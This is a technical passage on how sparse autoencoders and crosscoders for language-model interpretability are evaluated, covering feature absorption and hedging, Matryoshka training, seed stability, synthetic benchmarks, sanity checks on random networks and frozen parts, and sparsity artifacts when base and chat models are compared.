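This estimate is much less precise than the one for synthetic data. In one Gemma layer, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low. Low overlap also doesn't show that the latents are correct, because a rotated set of perpendicular features has no overlap either.

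*A is for Absorption* found that individual first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B worked best at an L0 of only 25 to 100. Later work used different dictionaries and tests. Some of those tests used a classifier that combines 16 latents, which can make up for errors in any one of them. A dictionary may also have no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to mix fewer features than at 200, while others seemed to mix more. A high L0 harmed JumpReLU autoencoders less than BatchTopK autoencoders, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

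Raising L0 late in training does not reliably correct wrong features. In the synthetic data, autoencoders whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong features, while those whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct ones.

### Narrow dictionaries and hedging

A dictionary can also have too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when a feature has no latent of its own but is correlated with a feature that does, the second feature's latent includes part of the first. They call this hedging.

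The parent and child from the absorption example show the effect when the dictionary has only one latent. The parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. If the latent points along the parent, it misses the child completely, and the average squared error is 0.050. The best direction contains 0.24 parts child for each part parent and lowers the error to 0.038. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent at these rates, the child's component came out at about a quarter of the parent's. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent this mixing, because the latent fires on the same inputs with or without the child component.

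Hedging can also occur when features are correlated but not hierarchical. In another test, the second feature occurred in 20% of inputs that contained the first and in 10% of the rest. An autoencoder with one latent hedged under a weak penalty but not under a strong one, because the mixed latent also fired on inputs with only the second feature, which the strong penalty discouraged. When the correlation was negative, the latent gained a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. With two latents, the autoencoder learned both features correctly whether the correlation was positive or negative.

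| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Features involved | One has a latent, the other does not | Both have latents |
| Relation between them | Any correlation | Usually parent and child |
| Main cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Change to the general latent | Encoder and decoder both take in the other feature | Encoder excludes the child, decoder stays correct |
| Worse in | Narrow dictionaries | Wide dictionaries |

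To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both the original and the enlarged version on the same text. If an old latent was hedging, its decoder direction should lose the component that a new latent now represents. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. They used the decoder because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

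In one case, a single added latent came to fire on stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most to it had fired on the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link stylesheets.

In dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero. The steep decline with dictionary size is better evidence of hedging than the small amount that remained in the widest dictionaries, because old and new latents may both move mostly along the directions in which activations vary most. Comparing against random directions would not fully correct for this.

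In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues report a median hedging score of 0.014 for selected latents in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They compute this score as one minus the absolute cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder. Hedging as defined above changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so a low score doesn't rule out hedging.

No dictionary size that researchers have tested avoids both absorption and hedging. A dictionary with one latent for every true feature would remove the cause of hedging, but the sparsity penalty would still favour absorption wherever one feature implies another. Shrinking the dictionary removes the latents for specific features that absorb a parent feature, but those specific features are still in the activations, so the remaining latents hedge.

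### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders change the training objective so that one dictionary can hold both general and specific latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the smallest dictionary consists of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Each must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, and training adds up their errors:

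$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Versions with a sparsity penalty add it at each level.

The example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for words starting with S is in the inner dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in the outer dictionary. If the S latent stays off on "short", the inner dictionary cannot reconstruct any of that word, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. With "short" in 5% of inputs, this adds 0.05 to the loss. Absorption reduces the penalties by a total of about $0.08\lambda$ over the two levels, so it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.6. In an ordinary autoencoder, absorption lowered the loss for any positive $\lambda$.

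On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka autoencoder and 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder. The Matryoshka autoencoder needed an average of one latent per first letter, and the BatchTopK autoencoder needed three. Both used the same model, training data and L0, so most of the gaps in the BatchTopK latents must come from its objective, which is some of the clearest evidence that absorption is an artifact.

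The Matryoshka autoencoder's drawbacks were modest. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the autoencoder it was compared against, and took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions were about as good as with other autoencoders at higher values of L0.

However, the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge. In the "short" example, the S latent has to represent "short" on its own in the inner dictionary, so its best direction again includes some of the child. The order of the latents can also be misleading. A concept may appear in the smallest dictionary because it is common in the text, even if the model does not represent it as more general than the concepts in later levels.

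Chanin and colleagues try to make hedging and absorption cancel out. Hedging adds the child feature to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so they balance the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a synthetic test with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 produced almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting autoencoder did better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a standard Matryoshka one on sparse probing, feature splitting and one test of how well latents isolate concepts. They show that one weight cannot always balance every parent and child, so they suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

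### What each encoder can separate

The encoder's activation function determines the shape of the region in which a latent can fire. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of encoder therefore assumes a particular arrangement of concepts and works less well for others.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Suppose one concept lies at a strength of 1 along some direction and another at 3. A latent that points along this direction and fires at 1 will also fire at 3. A latent that points the other way could fire at 1 and not at 3, but it would also fire at 0. No single latent can pick out the weaker concept, even though a pair of thresholds, one below it and one above it, could.

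A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest latents for each input, so the region of input space where a given latent is active can have a more complicated shape. These regions depend mostly on the input's angle. Every input gets the same number of active latents, however many dimensions its concept occupies.

Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic clusters, each standing for a concept. When a flat boundary could separate a cluster from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents for it reached an F1 score of 1. Otherwise, they never exceeded 0.5. A second dataset had five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK autoencoders explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when they had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and did not have this problem.

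They also designed SpaDE, an encoder that compares each activation vector with a set of learned landmark points. The latents for the nearest landmarks fire. Their number can vary, but their strengths always add up to 1. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, it had the most selective latents for all ten classes tested, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns and petrol pumps.

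These results favour SpaDE partly because clusters suit an encoder that measures distance. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE is also built on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and that it can divide one concept among several latents. Their experiments also cover only mutually exclusive concepts, such as image classes. A token in a language model can be a noun, start with S and appear in French text all at once, and an encoder built around separate clusters may handle such combinations poorly.

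Bhalla and colleagues describe the same choice, between latents as directions and latents as points, in terms of which reconstructions are possible. A reconstruction built from directions can extend as far as the latents' strengths allow, while one built from points is a weighted average of those points and stays in the region between them. Points may suit a loop such as the days of the week, and directions suit a concept that can grow stronger without limit.

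### Different random seeds

Researchers can also change only the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Latents have no fixed order, so they paired them one to one between the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

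The two runs shared only 42% of their latents. For a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. The closest latent in the other run responded to something unrelated.

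Wider dictionaries shared fewer latents, and longer training increased the share. ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on latent strengths shared more than TopK ones. Leask and colleagues had found close matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries, but Paulo and Belrose point out that such high figures came from ReLU autoencoders with fewer latents than their own. Leask and colleagues' test was also looser, since it did not require one-to-one pairs.

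Latents that differ between seeds can still reflect real structure in the model. Two runs can find the same circle, for example, and each divide it into eight parts with different boundaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this. The latents that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Those that did not recur had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. But together they reflected low-dimensional spaces that did recur, which each run had divided differently.

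Agreement across seeds is also limited evidence that latents are true features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, returns the same directions every time, and these need not be true features. Absorption should likewise recur across seeds, because the loss rewards the same gap in the S latent in every run. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal arbitrary choices made during training, but not a bias that all the runs share.

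For the same reason, a more stable method is not necessarily more accurate. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell when they allowed more active latents, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most dictionaries need more of them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the weights to make latents more consistent. The penalty could help training find the true features, or it could push every run towards the same wrong ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same latents across runs or sparsity levels.

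Runs can also agree because they share a random seed and so are not independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and the shared seed probably explains part of why the matching worked.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing either of two matched latents has the same effect on the model's output. This test is stricter than checking whether their directions are similar, but two latents that wrongly fail to fire on the same inputs could still pass on inputs where both fire. In DINOv2, more pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6.

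### Scores against known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines most of these difficulties in one synthetic dataset. The dataset has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, some are correlated, and rare features far outnumber common ones. The standard test uses dictionaries of only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

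In one experiment, five types of autoencoder were trained at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each setting. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best, but their F1 score peaked at about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The probes had a large advantage because autoencoders never see labels, but their score shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features more accurately. For most types of autoencoder, the scores hardly varied between seeds, so repeating the training with new seeds would not have revealed the errors.

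The dataset also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each the best fit to what is still unexplained. They had the best reconstruction of the five types but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features even less well. Its flexible encoder could apparently use the accidental overlap between features to fit the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in another synthetic test, several autoencoders explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features.

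Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders themselves are the bottleneck, since they fail on the benchmark even when every feature is a straight direction. Curved features therefore aren't needed to explain the failures, though they could add further errors in language models. The researchers also had to guess how many features a realistic dataset should have and how strongly those features should be correlated.

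Researchers can also test the evaluation metrics when the true features are known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies common metrics to 35 autoencoders trained on this dataset, to versions with random weights or shuffled decoder directions, and to a perfect dictionary built from the true features. If a metric ranks a damaged autoencoder close to the perfect dictionary, it cannot show that the latents of a language model are correct.

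## Sparse autoencoders tested on random networks and with random parts

Researchers have no perfect dictionary to compare against for a real language model, but they can remove the effects of training from either the model or the sparse autoencoder and see whether a score falls. If an autoencoder scores as well on a random network as on a trained one, the score does not depend on what the model learned. If an autoencoder with random parts scores as well as a normal one on the same trained model, the score does not depend on learning the dictionary. A score can fail one test and pass the other. For example, if a trained model groups texts by subject, even a random direction may pick out texts on one subject.

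### Pythia models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the weight randomization test for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model:

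- the trained model;
- the model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training;
- a re-randomized model, in which Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaces each trained weight matrix;
- a second re-randomized model, which keeps the trained embeddings;
- a control with all the trained weights, which receives fresh noise in place of an embedding every time a token appears.

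They trained TopK autoencoders, with 32 active latents per token, at many layers of each version and took 100 random latents from each autoencoder. The open model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent from texts on which it fired. They then gave the model new texts with some tokens marked, and it used the description to classify the marks as correct or incorrect. The auto-interpretability score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

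For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. On measures of reconstruction, the random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text did not change this pattern.

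The control scores low even though it keeps every trained weight. This means that the auto-interpretability score depends on whether a token produces similar activations each time it appears, a consistency that the random networks preserve and the control destroys.

The re-randomized null models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, especially in how strongly the latents fired. Heap and colleagues think this is because training changes the size of the weights, and re-randomizing them with matched noise preserves that change. Comparing the trained model with the step-0 model alone would have exaggerated the effect of training on these measures.

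### Why random networks have readable latents

Text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the words in a language. A random layer can pass this structure on. Suppose that an activation vector is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ lists their strengths, nearly all of them zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is the same. An autoencoder can therefore learn latents that fire on the same inputs as before, with new decoder directions.

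In the simplest case, $z$ records which token is present. Every "small" enters the network as the same vector, and the random layer maps it to another vector that is also the same each time. Surrounding words change the result, but if their effect is weak enough, one latent can fire on "small" and little else. In the control, each "small" starts as a different vector, so there is no shared direction to learn.

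Real layers also contain a nonlinear step, so Heap and colleagues tried synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them present at a time. They passed these data and Gaussian noise through a small random network with a ReLU, and measured how well autoencoders could reconstruct each at each level of sparsity. Before the random network, the autoencoders reconstructed the sparse data far better than the noise. Afterwards, they did almost as well on the noise. The architecture of random layers may therefore create structure that looks sparse, in addition to preserving sparse structure from the data. The experiments do not show which effect matters more in Pythia.

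They also do not explain why the gap between trained and random models narrows with size. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. But in their check on the 1-billion-parameter model, a dictionary with 4,096 latents, only four of which were active for each input, scored about as well as one with 131,072 latents.

### Latents that fire on one token or on many

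The examples in the paper suggest that the average score misses whether a latent responds to meaning or only to a piece of text. One latent from a step-0 network fires on the token "trainers". Its description mentions people who train others, but its strongest examples include Asics running shoes and equipment for medical training. Another latent, from a re-randomized network, fires on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Both respond to a piece of text regardless of its meaning, as do some latents in trained models, such as one in the first layer of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model that fires on "Security".

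Heap and colleagues measured this by taking each latent's strongest examples and computing the entropy of its total activation across different tokens. The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires only on "small" and $\log 8$, or about 2.1, for one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens.

In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was mostly lower and did not rise this way. The control had high entropy throughout because its latents fired on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone is not evidence of an abstract concept.

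Auto-interpretability scores and token coverage are more useful together. In the random versions of the largest model, latents that covered more tokens had lower scores, meaning that their descriptions predicted their activations less well. Only the trained model had latents that covered many tokens and still had high scores.

An average can hide such a difference completely. Suppose a random network has 90 single-token latents that score 0.95 and 10 muddled ones that score 0.55, while a trained network has 60 single-token latents that score 0.95 and 40 broader ones that score 0.85. Both networks average 0.91.

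Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* had raised this point about the first version of the paper. One noted that all the sampled latents from random networks fired on single tokens, and gave a latent for position in the text as an example of one that a random network would not produce. But some models add a fixed vector for each position to the input, and a random version of such a model could have positional latents for the same reason that it has single-token ones.

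### Scores that separate trained from random networks

Heap and colleagues cite the one-layer experiment by Bricken and colleagues as one where auto-interpretability scores distinguished the trained network from the shuffled one. However, the median score was higher for the shuffled network, which had many single-token latents, while the trained network did better on two other measures.

One was a researcher's own ratings. Apart from the single-token latents, the shuffled network's latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations of them that made much sense.

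The other measure tested each latent's effect on the output. Anthropic's model Claude used the description of a latent to judge which tokens the latent should make more likely to come next. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.50, the level of guessing, for the shuffled one. The shuffled network's score was inevitable, since a latent can't have sensible effects on the output if the weights after it are random. The test is more useful for checking latents within a trained model.

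Board games allow a stricter test. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models, one trained on chess games and one on Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, yet linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations. This gives a long list of properties whose correct values are known, such as whether there is a knight on f3.

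Karvonen and colleagues scored autoencoders in two ways. For coverage, they found the latents that best detect each property and averaged their F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that are right about some property at least 95% of the time they fire, then used those latents to predict the board in 1,000 other games.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
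|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The coverage figures overstate how well the random networks do. A latent that fired at every position would find every case of a property, with a precision equal to the property's frequency $p$, so its F1 would be $2p/(1+p)$. A chessboard holds at most 32 pieces, and there are 768 combinations of piece and square, so the latent's F1 would average up to 0.08. In Othello, where discs fill the board and there are 128 combinations, it would average up to about 0.4. The random networks' scores of 0.11 in chess and 0.27 in Othello therefore require little or no information about the board.

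One reason this test separated the networks clearly, when the scores on Pythia did not, is that a latent can get a high auto-interpretability score for any trigger that is easy to describe, but a high board score only for a property on the list. The move "Nf3" puts a knight on f3, but whether the knight is still there ten moves later depends on the moves in between, and a latent for a single token cannot track that. Heap and colleagues offer another reason, which may also be right. Rare words in language tend to correspond to concepts, whereas a useful concept in a board game need not be rare.

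The board scores require researchers to choose the properties in advance, so a latent for a concept they left out doesn't raise the score. No complete list of such properties exists for a general language model. The first-letter test for absorption also checks latents against known answers, but it covers only one narrow skill.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

The second question is whether the scores depend on learning the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, keeps the trained language model and restricts the autoencoder in one of three ways:

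- With a frozen decoder, the direction that each latent adds stays random, and the encoder still learns when the latent fires.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent detects a random direction, and training can adjust only its threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.

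The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents. Besides explained variance, Korznikov and colleagues measured single-latent probing, which picks the latent that best separates texts on, say, two professions and uses it as a classifier. They also measured causal editing. In one example, the researchers copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160:

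| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fourth measure was an auto-interpretability score, where guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

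The paper's conclusion that the restricted autoencoders match the fully trained one holds only if one picks the best restricted version separately for each score. The near-ties in explained variance, auto-interpretability and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the one in probing comes from the frozen decoder. Fully freezing either the encoder or the decoder makes reconstruction much worse. The frozen versions did better with JumpReLU autoencoders, but even then they explained only about 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.85 after full training.

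Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Because each version had only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well.

The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts alone, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a poor result. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the ties at those layers show that the edits hardly worked for any version.

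Probing uses only the pattern of firing, which comes from the encoder. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so a good probing score is unsurprising in that case. Freezing the encoder is the harder test, and the score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. But the activations come from a trained model, so a random latent can also pick up distinctions that the model learned. Repeating the test on a random network would help separate the two explanations.

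The frozen decoder with the highest explained variance was not entirely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the overall spread of the model's activations. This raised explained variance from 0.43, for directions drawn evenly from the whole space, to 0.57.

### What a soft-frozen decoder can still learn

A minimum similarity of 0.8 sounds strict, but it allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction $r$ is almost perpendicular to any particular target $t$, with a typical cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02. Treat the two as exactly perpendicular and let training move the latent to

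$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t.$$

This vector has length 1, because $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Its similarity to the start is 0.8, which the rule allows, and its similarity to the target is 0.6, about thirty times the chance level. The closest of 73,728 random starts would have a similarity of about 0.09 to the target before training, and training could raise that to about 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given target having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any of the random starts is below $10^{-300}$, so a soft-frozen latent cannot point exactly along a chosen true feature. The calculation doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6 to that feature, which is above the 0.4 threshold that Leask and colleagues used for related latents in Gemma.

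Several imperfect latents can also approximate a target better together than one can alone. If $n$ latents each have a similarity of 0.6 to the same target, and their remaining parts are unrelated to each other, their sum captures a share $n/(n + 1.78)$ of the target's variance. This share is 36% for one latent, 69% for four and 85% for ten. An autoencoder with 160 active latents per token has some room to combine latents this way.

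Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit. The table adds their results for a fully frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions, and the highest similarity that each limit allows with a perpendicular target:

| Minimum similarity to start | Highest similarity to target | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
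| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

They emphasise that probing and editing barely change between 0.80 and 0.95. But the first two rows suggest that most of the soft-frozen decoder's success on explained variance and editing comes from the small part that it learns. Letting each direction turn by just 18 degrees closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between a frozen and a fully trained decoder, and about three quarters of the gap in editing. Probing stays roughly level in the first four rows, as expected, because the score doesn't use the decoder.

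The soft-frozen result still shows that a good score is weak evidence that the individual directions are accurate. At a similarity of 0.8, the random start makes up 64% of a direction's squared length, yet autoencoders built from such directions can score almost as well as normal ones.

Ordinary training may produce a milder version of the same problem. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still near their random starting points. If many of them never move far, that would help explain why autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different latents. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares the agreement between seeds with the agreement between random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged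 while the similarity of decoder directions between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level.

### A synthetic test with 3,200 features

Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic data with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present in each input. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

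In a second version, some features appeared in 6% of inputs and others in only one of every 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while missing nearly every feature.

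These data are more crowded than a language model's activations are likely to be. Suppose that all features have strength 1 and that an encoder's direction matches that of one true feature. Its output is about 1 when that feature is present. When the feature is absent, the 20 features that are present produce interference with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$, which exceeds 1 about 1.3% of the time. With one such encoder for each feature, a typical input would therefore produce outputs above 1 for about 40 absent features, twice the number present.

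If layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 randomly arranged features with 225 present at once, in line with the estimate by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the same calculation would give about 50 absent features with readings above 1. That is less than a quarter of the number present. The recovery rates of 7–9% are therefore a poor estimate of the share of true features an autoencoder finds in Gemma.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves fewer other solutions for training to find. They doubt that the advantage carries over to language models, because TopK autoencoders with frozen parts also scored close to fully trained ones on language model activations. But the paper itself shows that these scores are uninformative, so TopK's latents could be more accurate on real activations without scoring any higher.

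The ranking of designs is unsettled in any case. In the earlier experiments on the SynthSAEBench data, Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best. In this paper, they came last on the same data and TopK came first. The two studies measured recovery differently and used different training settings, and either difference could explain why the rankings disagree.

### Evidence about a single latent

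Neither group concludes that the latents of trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, then changed the title to one about the metrics. They state that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each score separately.

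Suppose a latent is described as firing on deceptive text and has an auto-interpretability score of 0.9. That score alone is weak evidence that the model represents deception, because a latent for the single token "lie" could score just as high in a network that has learned nothing. The evidence is stronger if the latent fires on many different words and the description still predicts when it fires, since the random Pythia models did not produce such latents.

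The experiments with frozen decoders raise a separate doubt about the latent's direction. The latent might fire on the right texts even though its decoder direction is largely noise left over from the start of training. This noise wouldn't affect a monitor that only checks whether the latent fires. But someone who adds the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour would also add the noise, and would need to compare the effect on the model's output with that of a random direction of the same length.

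## Sparsity artifacts when a base model is compared with its fine-tuned version

Developers fine-tune a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations and feedback. Unwanted behaviours such as flattery often appear at this stage, so researchers want to know what fine-tuning changed. A common tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Its sparsity penalty can make a concept the base model already had look as if fine-tuning added it.

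### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For each token, the crosscoder reads the activations of both models, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, and computes one set of latent values from the pair. Latent $j$ has a single value $f_j$ but two decoder directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, one for rebuilding each model's activations. The loss is

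$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent has no use for a base direction, and the penalty shrinks that direction to zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

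This score is 1 if the base direction is zero, 0.5 if the lengths are equal and 0 if the chat direction is zero.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with most shared by both models and between four and five thousand specific to each. The researchers took the model-specific latents as signs of concepts learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but warned that they could not readily interpret most of these latents.

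*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the base model can have a concept even when the base direction is zero. It identified two ways this can happen, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

### Complete shrinkage

Suppose that a concept has strength 0.5 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model whenever it occurs, and that $\lambda = 0.4$. If its latent contributes an amount $A$ to the chat reconstruction and $B$ to the base reconstruction, the loss is

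$$(0.5 - A)^2 + (0.2 - B)^2 + 0.4\,(A + B).$$

The loss is lowest at $A = 0.3$ and $B = 0$. Reconstructing the base model's share in full would remove an error of 0.04 but add a penalty of 0.08. The base direction therefore has length zero and $\Delta$ is 1, even though the concept is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

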